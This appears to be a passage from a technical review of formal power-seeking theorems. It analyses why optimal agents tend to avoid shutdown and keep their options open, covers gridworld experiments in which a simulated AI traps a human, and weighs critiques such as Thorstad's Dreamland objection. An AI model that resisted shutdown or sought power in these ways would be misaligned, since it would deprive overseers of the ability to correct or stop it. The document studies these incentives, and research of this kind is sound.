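Going from nine rooms to 99 adds only 0.09 to the POWER of Hub but makes it ten times less likely that shutdown is optimal. The corollary alone guarantees much less than the table shows: only that shutdown is not the winner in a majority of any orbit. The figure of 1/10 comes from the symmetry between all ten final states. If a reward function gives every state a different value, Off is the best final state in exactly a tenth of its orbit. Turner's dissertation also includes general lower bounds, under which a greater proportion of goals leads to power-seeking as the power at stake grows.

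At this fork, unlike in the choice between college and trade school, the action that seeks more POWER also tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues' general rule is that if two actions lead to sets of RSDs that do not overlap, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to be average-optimal and to seek more POWER. They expect such forks to be reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. Trade school and college do not form such a fork, because the careers open after college are also open after trade school.

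The numbers depend on how finely the model distinguishes outcomes. Suppose the designer represented shutdown by nine terminal states instead of one, for example one for each place the robot could be when it is switched off, and the agent could choose among them. Shutdown would then be optimal in half of all draws.

### Destinations without routes

Theorem 6.13 restricts where an agent ends up but not how it gets there, as the example of a robot in a room with a vase illustrates. Turner and colleagues expect optimal policies to tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

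Suppose the room has four positions in which the robot can remain, and the robot can break the vase at any time but never repair it. With the vase intact, the robot can reach eight final states, four with a whole vase and four with a broken one, so POWER at γ = 1 is 8/9 under uniform rewards. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only four, and POWER is 4/5. In half of all reward draws, however, the best of the eight states has a broken vase, so the robot must eventually break it. Waiting another step is average-optimal in every draw, but breaking the vase now is average-optimal in only half of them. The robot can therefore have a tendency to keep its options open at every step and still end up breaking the vase in half of all draws.

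Average optimality also ignores delay, as in the example of the ten-step and twenty-step roads. If Off and one room at the fork each give a reward of 1 per step and every other state gives 0, going to either is average-optimal, but only shutdown is Blackwell-optimal, because it is one step nearer. The paper defines the limit of discounted optimal policies separately from average-optimal policies, and Theorem 6.13 applies only to the average-optimal ones. When rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, two final states almost never tie, so the two criteria rarely select different final states. In the uniform example, shutdown is Blackwell-optimal in one draw out of ten, the same fraction as for average optimality.

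### A ghost that moves at random

Randomness in the environment can break the symmetry that these results need, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that one of the ghosts in Pac-Man moves at random. A player that dies immediately reaches one particular game-over screen with certainty, so the RSD for immediate death has a single entry of 1. Later game-over screens vary with the random ghost's position, which spreads the RSDs for later deaths over several screens. Exchanging states only rearranges the entries and cannot turn two entries of 0.5 into a single 1. Neither Proposition 6.12 nor Corollary 6.14 therefore applies to the choice between dying now and surviving.

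The conclusion can fail along with the proof. One counterexample is a game with six states: a starting position, a screen for dying immediately and four later screens. The player can die now or choose between two gambles, each of which leads with equal probability to one of two later screens, with no screen shared between the gambles. With independent uniform rewards, dying now is optimal in 38% of draws, compared with 33% if each gamble were a single certain outcome. But when the six rewards are 81, 80, 78, 72, 54 and 0, dying now gives strictly the highest average reward in 384 of the 720 permutations and surviving does in the other 336, so dying now is optimal for most of the orbit.

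This happens because each gamble may end on a much worse screen, so a certain, fairly good outcome is often better. More chances to survive make dying now the best choice less often, in only 46% of permutations with a third gamble of the same kind and rewards spaced in the same way. The real game offers far more ways to survive, so the conclusion about Pac-Man may well hold with a random ghost, but it would need a different proof. Turner and colleagues leave sets of RSDs that are "almost similar" to future work.

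### Discount rates close to 1

Results at γ = 1 can also apply to agents that discount. Because POWER is continuous in γ, an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at every discount rate close enough to 1. The size of the difference at a given γ depends on the environment. For example, if the nine rooms lie beyond a corridor of a hundred states, the POWER of Hub is 0.5 + 0.4γ¹⁰⁰.

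| γ | Hub, rooms next door | Hub, rooms beyond the corridor | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.646 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.862 | 0.5 |
| limit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 has almost no more POWER at the entrance to the corridor than it has when switched off.

Continuity applies only to POWER. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect the probability that an outcome is average-optimal with the probability that it is optimal at γ near 1. They also conjecture that an optimal agent with γ near 1 will usually amass resources to gain power, at the expense of anyone else in its environment. The results in the limit only partly support this conjecture, since resources that the agent can always regain do not affect POWER at γ = 1. The conjecture is more plausible for resources that an agent can lose permanently, for instance because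 another agent takes and keeps them. A finite MDP cannot represent a stock of resources that grows without end.

### Measuring POWER on a grid

In experiments published in 2022, Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI measured POWER in gridworlds, where an agent moves between neighbouring cells or stays where it is. Harris drew reward functions that gave every cell an independent uniform reward between 0 and 1, computed an optimal policy for each function, and averaged the results to get each cell's POWER.

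On a three-by-three grid, the agent had the most POWER in the centre, as expected. The definition gives exact values at the two extremes of γ. When γ approaches 0, only the next step counts. The agent can choose among three cells from a corner, four from the middle of an edge and five from the centre, so POWER is 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83 respectively. At γ = 1, POWER is 0.9 in every cell, because the agent can reach the best of the nine cells from any of them.

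The main experiment used a maze. At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and all junctions had about the same POWER. At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compared two junctions with the same number of exits, one at least ten steps from the far corner and the other no more than seven steps from any cell. A short-sighted agent had about equal POWER at both, but a farsighted agent had more at the central one. POWER also shifted from depending on local position to depending on global position when Harris raised γ from 0.1 to 0.99 on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

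Every cell of such a maze is reachable from every other, so by Proposition 5.5 the differences in POWER must vanish as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01, and cells ten steps apart by at most about 0.1. Harris nevertheless interprets the maze results as POWER concentrating in ever fewer states as the horizon grows, and suggests that several farsighted agents might therefore compete for those states. In Harris's animation across discount rates, the colours run from the lowest to the highest POWER in each frame, so a small difference at one γ looks as large as a big difference at another. The experiments show which cells have more POWER, but they do not imply that a farsighted agent has more to gain from holding them.

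Harris's claim that POWER always rises with the planning horizon holds on these grids, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in general. On the eight-state map, the agent cannot stay at A2, and the POWER of A1 falls as γ rises.

In reply to a comment, Harris hypothesized that an agent pursuing a fixed goal would first move to states with high POWER, then use up its options as it approached the goal until it had none left. The robot that eventually breaks the vase behaves this way. Harris proposed testing the hypothesis by plotting POWER along an agent's path.

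### A second agent on the grid

The next experiments added a second agent, with one agent standing for a human and the other for an AI. For each pair of reward functions, the human first learns an optimal policy without the AI. That policy stays fixed while the AI learns the best response to it, which models an AI that learns much faster than people. The human's POWER is the average normalised value of its fixed policies once the AI is acting, and the AI's POWER is the average value of its best responses.

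On a three-by-three grid, when the human and the AI had the same reward function, they had equal POWER at each of the 81 joint positions, and the human had more POWER when the AI had more options. When their reward functions were independent, the human instead had less POWER when the AI had more options. The human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, and less when the AI was in the centre. The AI still had more POWER when it had more options. Harris concludes that, at least in these settings, agents with unrelated goals tend to compete unless someone actively works to align their goals.

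Part of this competition is built into the design. Each agent's reward depends on the positions of both, so the AI changes the human's reward whenever it moves, even when it leaves every cell open to the human. The human also never adapts to the AI, so the AI's freedom harms the human more than it would if the human could respond.

In the last part of the series, Harris used a larger, more complicated grid and barred the agents from occupying the same cell, which made the conflict between them stronger. If the agents were farsighted enough, the AI gained POWER from being able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. To trap the human, it had to stand at the mouth of the corridor and give up its own freedom of movement. In the case Harris describes, the AI had more POWER when it kept its own options open than when it blocked the human, but being able to choose still added to its POWER.

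In the limit, being trapped by the AI matters more than being far from the center of the maze. A human in an awkward corner of an open maze can walk out, and the effect of that delay disappears as γ approaches 1. But if the AI can hold the human in a corridor forever, the human loses access to the rest of the maze, and that loss remains at γ = 1.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot on a small grid learned to increase a human's power, defined by a measure other than POWER, with γ = 0.99 for both agents. A locked door blocked the human from some of its possible goals. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the human's way, although it never had to guess which goal the human was pursuing.

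## Goals over whole histories as the horizon grows

The average-optimal agent at the fork with nine rooms cares only about where it ends up, so extra time gives it nothing more to choose between. Other goals also depend on the route. Someone who wants to make a particular film needs every frame to be right, not just the last one. Turner extended the theory to agents with these goals. Such an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function u, which assigns one number to each complete sequence of observations over T steps.

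The extension needs little of the machinery of MDPs, because the proofs about POWER and optimality only compare finite sets of vectors. If there are d possible outcomes, a lottery is a list of d probabilities, u is a list of d numbers, and the expected utility of a lottery a is the sum a·u. Let A be the set of lotteries that one first action leaves open, and C the set of all lotteries the agent can bring about. When u is drawn from a distribution D, the probability that A contains an optimal choice is

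p_D(A ≥ C) = P( max a·u over all a in A ≥ max c·u over all c in C ).

RSDs are one example of such vectors, with states as the outcomes. If the outcomes are whole observation histories instead, the agent does not need to observe the full state of its world.

### An agent that flips pixels

In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it dies, which means the image freezes and the agent's later actions have no effect. Any other first flip leaves it in control for all the remaining steps.

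Suppose the image has four pixels, all off at the start, and T = 10. Dying leads to a single history, in which the image with only pixel 1 lit appears ten times. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has four choices at each of the nine remaining steps. Different choices always produce different histories, because two successive images show which pixel changed. Flipping pixel 2 therefore leaves 4⁹ = 262,144 possible histories, and each extra step multiplies that number by four. Flipping pixel 3 or 4 leaves just as many, so only one of the 786,433 histories available at the start involves dying.

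Turner's own version uses a 100-by-100-pixel image and a horizon of 50 steps. In that version, flipping pixel 2 leaves 10¹⁹⁶ histories possible.

We can count histories the same way for an action that reduces the agent's control without ending it. If starting with pixel 1 left the agent able to flip only pixels 1 and 2, it would have 2⁹ = 512 histories to choose from. Starting with pixel 2 would leave 512 times as many, and this ratio doubles with every extra step.

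### From counting histories to counting goals

Turner calls the link between the number of options and the number of goals the scaling law for instrumental convergence. Suppose a set of options A contains n separate copies of a set B. Then, for every utility function, A is at least as good as B under at least n/(n+1) of the function's permuted variants (its orbit). In the example, n is 262,144, so flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as dying under at least 262,144 out of every 262,145 variants.

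To see why, suppose a variant gives the frozen history higher utility than every history that starts with pixel 2. Swapping the frozen history's utility with that of any one of those 262,144 histories creates a variant that favours flipping pixel 2, because the highest utility now belongs to a history that only a living agent can produce. Each swap gives the highest utility to a different history, so the 262,144 swaps create 262,144 different variants.

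Two different variants that favour dying never lead to the same new variant, because the position of the highest value in the new variant shows which exchange produced it, and undoing that exchange recovers the original. Each variant that favours dying therefore has 262,144 partners of its own that favour flipping pixel 2, so at most one in 262,145 variants favours dying.

The word "weakly" matters because ties can be very common. For example, a utility function might give 1 to a single sequence of images and 0 to every other. Four pixels can show 16 different images, so there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of ten images, most of which the agent cannot produce. The function has one variant for each sequence. Flipping pixel 2 is strictly better than dying in 262,144 variants, dying is strictly better in one, and the two are equally good in the rest. If no two sequences have the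 same utility, dying is better in exactly one in every 262,145 variants.

The exchange always works in a deterministic environment, where each option always leads to the same history. It can fail when outcomes are random, as it did with the random ghost in Pac-Man. Turner agreed with a commenter that the law does not cover such cases unless there is a matching symmetry.

### Three kinds of goal in one environment

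Turner then kept the environment fixed and changed what the goal could depend on.

For goals over the final state, Turner models the environment as an MDP whose states record the time and whether the agent is alive. The last image then repeats forever, so it alone determines the average reward. In the four-pixel version, a surviving agent can end on any of 16 images, one for each combination of lit and unlit pixels, and Turner concludes that at least 16/17 of the variants of any reward function favour survival.

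The rules of the environment allow only eight of the sixteen images at the end of an episode. Every step flips exactly one pixel, so if the image starts blank, the number of lit pixels is even after an even number of steps and odd after an odd number. Turner's horizon is 50 steps, so a surviving agent can finish with zero, two or four pixels lit. Two pixels can be lit in six ways, which brings the total to eight images and the guaranteed share to 8/9. Sixteen would be correct if the agent could also leave the image unchanged for a step. In both cases, the number of reachable images stops growing as the horizon lengthens. After flipping pixel 2, the agent can reach four final images at T = 2, seven at T = 3 and eight at every longer horizon.

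A utility function over action-observation histories can also depend on the agent's own actions. A dead agent can still press the buttons that used to flip pixels. The image no longer changes, but each sequence of presses counts as a different history, so 4^(T−1) histories follow every first action, including the fatal one. Swapping the histories that follow dying with those that follow flipping pixel 2 turns each variant of the utility function that favours dying into one that favours flipping pixel 2, and vice versa, so the two groups of variants are equally large.

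If all utilities differ, dying is the best of the four first actions in a quarter of the variants, which is how often an agent would pick it at random. Turner expects optimal behaviour for such goals to look like "random twitching".

The table compares dying with flipping pixel 2 when no two outcomes have the same utility. Each entry is the share of variants in which dying is better.

| T | Goals over observation histories | Goals over the final state | Goals over action-observation histories |
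|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 262,145 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2 |
| 50 | 1 in 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2 |

A longer horizon does not strengthen the incentive to survive for every class of goals. Turner suggests that giving AIXI a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function. The reward function is much more constrained, because an MDP adds up the rewards of single states and cannot give an arbitrary value to each sequence of states.

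The number of reachable final states can take a very long time to level off, though. With 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, an agent that starts by flipping pixel 2 can reach about 10¹³³ final images. The maximum is 2⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, and the agent would need roughly 10,000 steps to be able to reach them all. Until then, lengthening the horizon adds reachable final states and strengthens the incentive to survive for goals over final states too.

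The Beal effect in computer chess is an experimental parallel. A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. When experimenters replaced these scores with random numbers, programs that looked further ahead still consistently beat programs that looked less far. They tended to choose moves that left their pieces with more legal moves later, because a branch with more positions at its end is more likely to contain an extreme random score. Having many moves available is also an advantage in real chess. The random scores correspond to an arbitrary goal over final states, and the search depth to the horizon.

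### What the goal has to ignore

The incentive arises in the pixel environment because a dead agent's button presses don't affect its observations, which are all its goal can depend on. If the webcam also showed which button the agent had just pressed, each sequence of presses would produce a different sequence of observations. Utility functions over observation histories would then behave like those over action-observation histories, and the incentive would disappear at every horizon.

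One critic found this hard to accept as a fact about instrumental convergence, because you can add a simple log of the agent's actions to any environment, however complex, and it seems odd that a log should remove every reason to stay alive. Turner answered that where the symmetry is complete, equal proportions of all reward distributions favour each action, so anyone who still sees convergence there has to explain in what sense it exists. The critic suggested weighting goals by how likely we are to encounter an AI that pursues them. This would give more weight to simple goals, and few plausible goals depend on every entry in a log.

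However, some goals that depend on actions are simple and useful. A commenter described a utility function that gives 0 to any history in which the agent disables its correction mechanism, and gives every other history a positive amount that depends on the final state. This function takes one line to write, and it makes disabling the mechanism worse than any alternative.

The difference between the classes also affects what we can infer from an agent's coherence. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences between lotteries that satisfy certain axioms of rationality are equivalent to maximising the expected value of some utility function. Turner shows that permuting the outcomes in these preferences permutes the utility function in the same way, so the same proportions apply to preferences and utility functions. Coherent preferences over observation histories are therefore some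 evidence that an agent will avoid dying in the pixel environment, whereas coherent preferences over action-observation histories are no evidence about what it will do.

### Do simple goals favour survival?

All these shares count every variant of a utility function equally. A commenter asked Turner whether the results would hold under a more realistic prior, such as one that favours simple functions. Simplicity is usually formalised as Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. A function with complexity K gets a weight of about 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves its weight.

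Rohin Shah replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. For every function that favours dying, there are many that favour survival, and each should take only a few more bits to specify, since a program can compute the original function and then swap some outcomes.

The critic pointed out that the program also has to specify which exchange to make. In the four-pixel example with T = 10, picking one of the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 exchanges takes 18 bits. Suppose the original function has complexity K and the routine that carries out the exchange takes c bits. Each partner has a weight of at least 2^(−K−c−18), and all 262,144 together have at least 2^(−K−c). The 18 bits exactly cancel the advantage in numbers, so the argument guarantees only that functions favouring survival have at least 2^(−c) times the weight of those favouring dying.

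Shah accepted this but still thought the guarantee was meaningful if c was small. The critic replied that the routine has to determine which histories the agent can produce, so it must contain a description of the environment. Even for a very simple environment, that description takes well over 100 bits. With c = 100, the guaranteed ratio is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is compatible with a prior that almost always favours dying. Shah withdrew the claim. Turner had published a similar bound for MDPs, with a constant that was supposed to be the same for every environment, and corrected it for the same reason.

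A weak lower bound is not evidence that simple goals favour dying. It counts only programs that start from a function favouring dying and then exchange outcomes, and many functions that favour survival also have short programs. In the four-pixel environment, one simple goal is to maximise the total number of lit pixels over all ten images. A survivor can score 31 on this goal, and a dead agent can score 10. But "change the image as little as possible" is just as simple, and only dying achieves it, because a living agent has to flip a pixel at every step. The frozen history is also one of the easiest to describe, whereas most of the 262,144 alternatives are irregular sequences that a program would have to list flip by flip.

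Turner's reply in the same discussion defends a different result, that goals over action-observation histories produce no general tendency towards survival. A utility function that gives 1 if the agent takes a certain action at a certain time, and 0 otherwise, has a short program whichever action it rewards. A simplicity prior should therefore leave this result roughly unchanged. The argument does not establish that simple goals over observation histories favour survival.

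A further difficulty is that complexity depends on the choice of programming language. Given any universal language and any utility function f, we can define a new language in which a program outputs f unless it begins with twenty zeros, in which case the rest of it runs in the old language. The new language can still express everything the old one could, but a program of random bits now outputs f with a probability of more than 99.9999%. Since f could favour either dying or survival, a preference for simplicity cannot settle the question until we specify the language, or the training process that takes its place.

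## From most reward functions to actual agents

The theorems count how many versions of a goal favour each outcome, and they hold regardless of how likely training is to give an agent each version. At the fork with nine rooms, shutdown is the best outcome in a tenth of the orbit of any reward function that gives every state a different value. If training is equally likely to give the agent each of these versions, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 0.9. If each version that favours shutdown is a hundred times likelier than each version that does not, the probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 100), or about 8%.

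Predicting what a trained agent will do also requires an assumption about how its goal affects its behaviour. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do outside small environments. Later work replaces this assumption with a weaker one and then examines which goals training could produce.

### Agents that do not optimise

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli represent any way of making decisions by a function f(X | θ), the probability that the agent's outcome is in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter can be a reward function or any other permutable setting.

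Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A version of θ favours A if it makes A more likely than B. The function is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every θ, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every version θ′ in the orbit of θ that favours A:

1. Each φᵢ turns θ′ into a version that favours B.
2. Each φᵢ·θ′ is an allowed parameter.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same version, even when they start from different versions that favour A.

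The main theorem (Theorem 3.6) states that every orbit then contains at least n times as many versions that favour B as versions that favour A. The proof counts partners, as in the pixel environment. The three conditions guarantee that each version that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B. The proof doesn't require an MDP, a reward or an optimal policy, but the agent's choices must depend on its parameter in the right way. The theorem does not apply to an agent that chooses A whatever its parameter is, because that agent cannot be retargeted.

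Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the definition with a Pac-Man player who can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. One of their decision rules is Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent chooses outcome o with probability proportional to e^(u(o)/T), where u(o) is the outcome's utility and T is a temperature. At a low temperature the agent nearly always picks the best outcome, and at a high one it picks almost at random. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The table gives the probability of dying. Each column covers two of the six assignments, because the two fruits can have the remaining utilities in either order.

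| Temperature T | Dying has utility 10 | Dying has utility 5 | Dying has utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 20 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 |

At T = 1 and T = 10, dying is the more likely result in two versions and surviving in four. This ratio comes from two permutations, one that swaps the utility of dying with that of the cherry and one that swaps it with that of the apple. If dying has a probability above one half, each swap gives that probability to the fruit instead. The two swaps put the highest utility on different fruits, so they never produce the same version, and n is 2.

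Above a temperature of about 10.4, the agent is more likely to survive than die in all six versions. At very high temperatures, it dies about a third of the time whatever its goal. By the theorem's count, such an agent has the most consistent tendency to survive, although it hardly responds to its goal. This tendency comes from having two fruits and only one ghost in the game, so the agent need not aim at survival.

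Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that minimise utility, that take the best of several random draws, or that choose at random from the top fraction of their options. They also cover satisficers, which choose at random among all outcomes above a threshold. With a threshold of 3 in the same example, surviving is more likely than dying in two versions and equally likely in the other four. A general theorem extends the result to every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. The theorem requires that B contain n copies of A and that the exchanges producing these copies leave the full set of options unchanged.

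### From reward settings to learned policies

The paper's larger example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a temple and collects items. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to go down a ladder. A rule that is retargetable over single actions tends to choose one of the other four. If the player dies unless it goes down the ladder, the rule still tends to choose one of those four, so the player tends to die. Under a rule that is retargetable over final outcomes, the player tends to survive. For a similar reason, goals over action-observation histories lost their general incentive to survive.

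Over 1,000 steps, an agent that leaves the first room can reach far more final screens than one that stays. For an agent that finds its favourite screen by exhaustive search, n is the number of final screens reachable by leaving divided by the number reachable by staying, rounded down. Real training does not search exhaustively, so Turner and Tadepalli also study learned policies. They give each kind of item a value and consider which policy an algorithm would learn. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any choice of values, so changing the values cannot retarget it towards the other rooms. Suppose a better algorithm trains an agent to stay and take the key because a key is worth more than a sword. If the developer swaps the two values, the agent will learn to leave and fetch the sword, provided the algorithm explores far enough to find it.

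Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. They predict that, under most reward functions, large-scale training with sufficiently good algorithms will produce agents that tend to seek power. They label as speculation their claim that different reward settings would give a capable agent different internal goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this conjecture goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument.

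The prediction is also still based on a count of possible reward function settings, but a developer uses only one. If a training process responds well to its reward function, developers can direct it through the setting they choose. The count of all possible settings is little evidence of whether they will choose well.

### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that training could have produced. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the reward function the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one available in each state visited during training.

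In their example, from the game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. This training was compatible with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns a new state in which the agent can either shut down or do something else. Let r(term) be the reward of the shutdown state, which the agent collects once. A recurrent state is one that the agent can return to for ever with certainty. If the agent follows a policy that reaches such a state and keeps returning to it, its expected discounted number of visits is

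V(γ) = E[ sum over t ≥ 1 of γ^(t−1) × (1 if the agent is in the recurrent state at step t, and 0 otherwise) ].

As γ approaches 1, V(γ) grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds 1. If V(γ) exceeds 1, all rewards are at least zero and shutdown is optimal, then r(term) must be higher than the recurrent state's reward, since the agent could have collected that reward more than once. Swapping the two rewards therefore makes survival strictly better. The swap affects only states outside training, so Krakovna and Kramar argue that the new goal is also compatible with training. With n such recurrent states there are n swaps, and at least n/(n+1) of the versions of the reward function favour avoiding shutdown.

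Suppose the agent can enter any of three rooms on its next step, or any of six others on its tenth step, and can stay in whichever it enters. For the near rooms, V is 1/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 at every γ above 0. For the far rooms, V is γ⁹/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 only when γ is above about 0.82. The guaranteed share is therefore 3/4 at γ = 0.5 and 9/10 at γ = 0.9. A longer horizon strengthens the result because V exceeds 1 for more rooms.

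The horizon has a larger effect that this guarantee does not capture. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent in a terminal state keeps collecting its reward at every step forever, whereas Krakovna and Kramar let it collect that reward only once. With just the three near rooms and independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is very large.

| γ | Chance that shutdown is optimal if it pays at every step | Chance if it pays once |
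|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 32 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 million |

At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a room collects its reward with a total weight of 100, so the one-time reward for shutdown has to be 100 times as large to match it. The requirement that rewards are never negative matters for the same reason. If rewards range uniformly from −1 to 1 and the shutdown reward is still received only once, the chance that shutdown is optimal falls towards 1 in 8 as γ approaches 1, not towards zero. This is the chance that all three rooms have negative rewards, in which case a farsighted agent does better to shut down than to keep collecting them.

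Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any training state. Their argument needs a second condition, that the agent could not have reached the new situation during training, for example because it belongs to a separate level of a game. Suppose the agent could have reached it but stayed where it received 1 per step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. If its goal gives a single reward of 5 for shutdown and 0 for a room in the new situation, leaving is worth 4.5, so the agent stays. If the two rewards are exchanged, the room gives 5 at every step and leaving is worth 45. An agent with the exchanged goal would have left during training, so that goal is not compatible with what the developers observed.

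The theorem depends most on the assumption that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls this assumption "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward" and notes that its exact statement is more complicated when there are infinitely many reward functions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the theorem still relies on an idealisation, which now concerns compatibility with training instead of optimality. CoinRun is poor evidence for a random draw. Most reward functions that fit the training levels assign arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar states, and an agent with such a goal would wander to arbitrary places in a new level. The actual agent ran straight to the end because training had selected a simple goal that the developers did not want.

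Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions, except for the second direction of separation, and call for work that relaxes them. They also restrict goals to discounted sums of rewards for individual states, which Tarsney regards as a general limitation of the power-seeking theorems.

### The distance from shutdown to disempowerment

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of these theorems but disputes what follows from it. The first objection in Thorstad's 2026 paper, "premise shifting", is that the theorems support the wrong step of the argument for catastrophe. That argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, whereas the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not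 why it was trying to do so.

Turner and colleagues try to connect their results to actual agents by conjecturing that farsighted agents usually accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad considers two ways to support this conjecture. One is to argue that an agent has to take resources from people to keep its options open. But an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people could remove options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

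The other way is to argue from what "power" means in the theorems, which is being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent can seek power in this sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Thorstad adds in a 2024 working paper that an agent could even seek it by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best. This happens on the eight-state map when the agent is rewarded only at End.

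This objection does not rule out a narrower use of the theorems. Krakovna and Kramar claim only that an agent that resists shutdown is a problem for its operators, even when the mistaken goal it pursues is harmless.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection, "threat durability", uses a modified version of the map with eight states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a closed network whose states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave.

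We can build the same thing at the fork with nine rooms by replacing Off with a Dreamland of m states, in each of which the agent can also stay. With ten states, Dreamland contains an exact copy of the options beyond Hub, with one dream state replacing Hub and the other nine replacing the rooms. Proposition 6.9 then implies that, for most reward distributions and at every discount rate, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going to Hub. The table shows the results in the average-reward limit when each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

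| States in Dreamland | Chance that entering is average-optimal | POWER on entering | POWER of Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 91 | 0.91 | 0.989 | 0.9 |
| 891 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

When Dreamland has a single state, it is ordinary shutdown, and the agent avoids it nine times out of ten. When it has 891 states, the agent enters voluntarily 99 times out of 100. Entering has the same result for the people outside in the first row and the last, because the agent stops affecting them.

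The example shows that POWER differs from influence, because POWER does not depend on whether the states an agent can choose among matter to anyone else. An agent in a large Dreamland has no influence on anyone, yet it has almost the highest POWER that rewards between 0 and 1 allow, because it can always move to whichever dream state it values most. Harris's corridor experiment is a partial converse, since the AI had to give up some of its own freedom of movement to trap the human.

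Dreamland also complicates the common shortcut of using shutdown avoidance as a test for power-seeking. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) focuses on shutdown because an AI that can no longer act has no power, so a power-seeking AI avoids shutdown under nearly every definition. A dreaming agent can still act, so it counts as having avoided shutdown, but it is as harmless as an agent that has been shut down.

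Thorstad poses a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If they agree that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger has an easy technical remedy: build a Dreamland and teach agents about it. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all the dream states alike, then the number of states no longer predicts behaviour, yet the case for shutdown avoidance relies on survival leading to many states and shutdown being only one.

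The defender's best reply to the first horn is that a prediction about most goals is not a way to fix a particular agent. Building Dreamland adds states to the model, but it does not make the agent care about the differences between them. An agent that wants to win at chess has no more reason to enter a Dreamland of a million states than one of ten. This reply is sound, but it considerably weakens the defender's position, because the same caution applies to the original prediction that agents avoid shutdown.

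The better defence is to accept the second horn of the dilemma and restrict the theorem to reward functions that give every dream state the same reward. Entering Dreamland is then average-optimal in one draw out of ten, the same as for Off, however large Dreamland is. Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows this restriction because it only requires permutations to stay within the allowed parameters. In their analysis of learned policies in Montezuma's Revenge, they already permute the values of four kinds of item instead of the rewards of individual screens.

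The theorems therefore still hold, contrary to Thorstad's suggestion that most of the results would be lost. But they don't establish which outcomes a real agent distinguishes, so the defender has to explain that separately. If the agent cares about many features of the outside world and none of its own idle states, shutdown remains one option among many. If it cares mainly about finishing a task, most of the apparent options outside may be as interchangeable as the dreams.

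### What a permutation says about one agent

Thorstad's third objection is the "motivational inertness" of permutations. In his example, an agent on the eight-state map assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the two states on the left where it can move around, 1 to each of the two on the right, and 0 to the other three. If the agent is farsighted, it shuts down. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the states on the right makes it go right instead.

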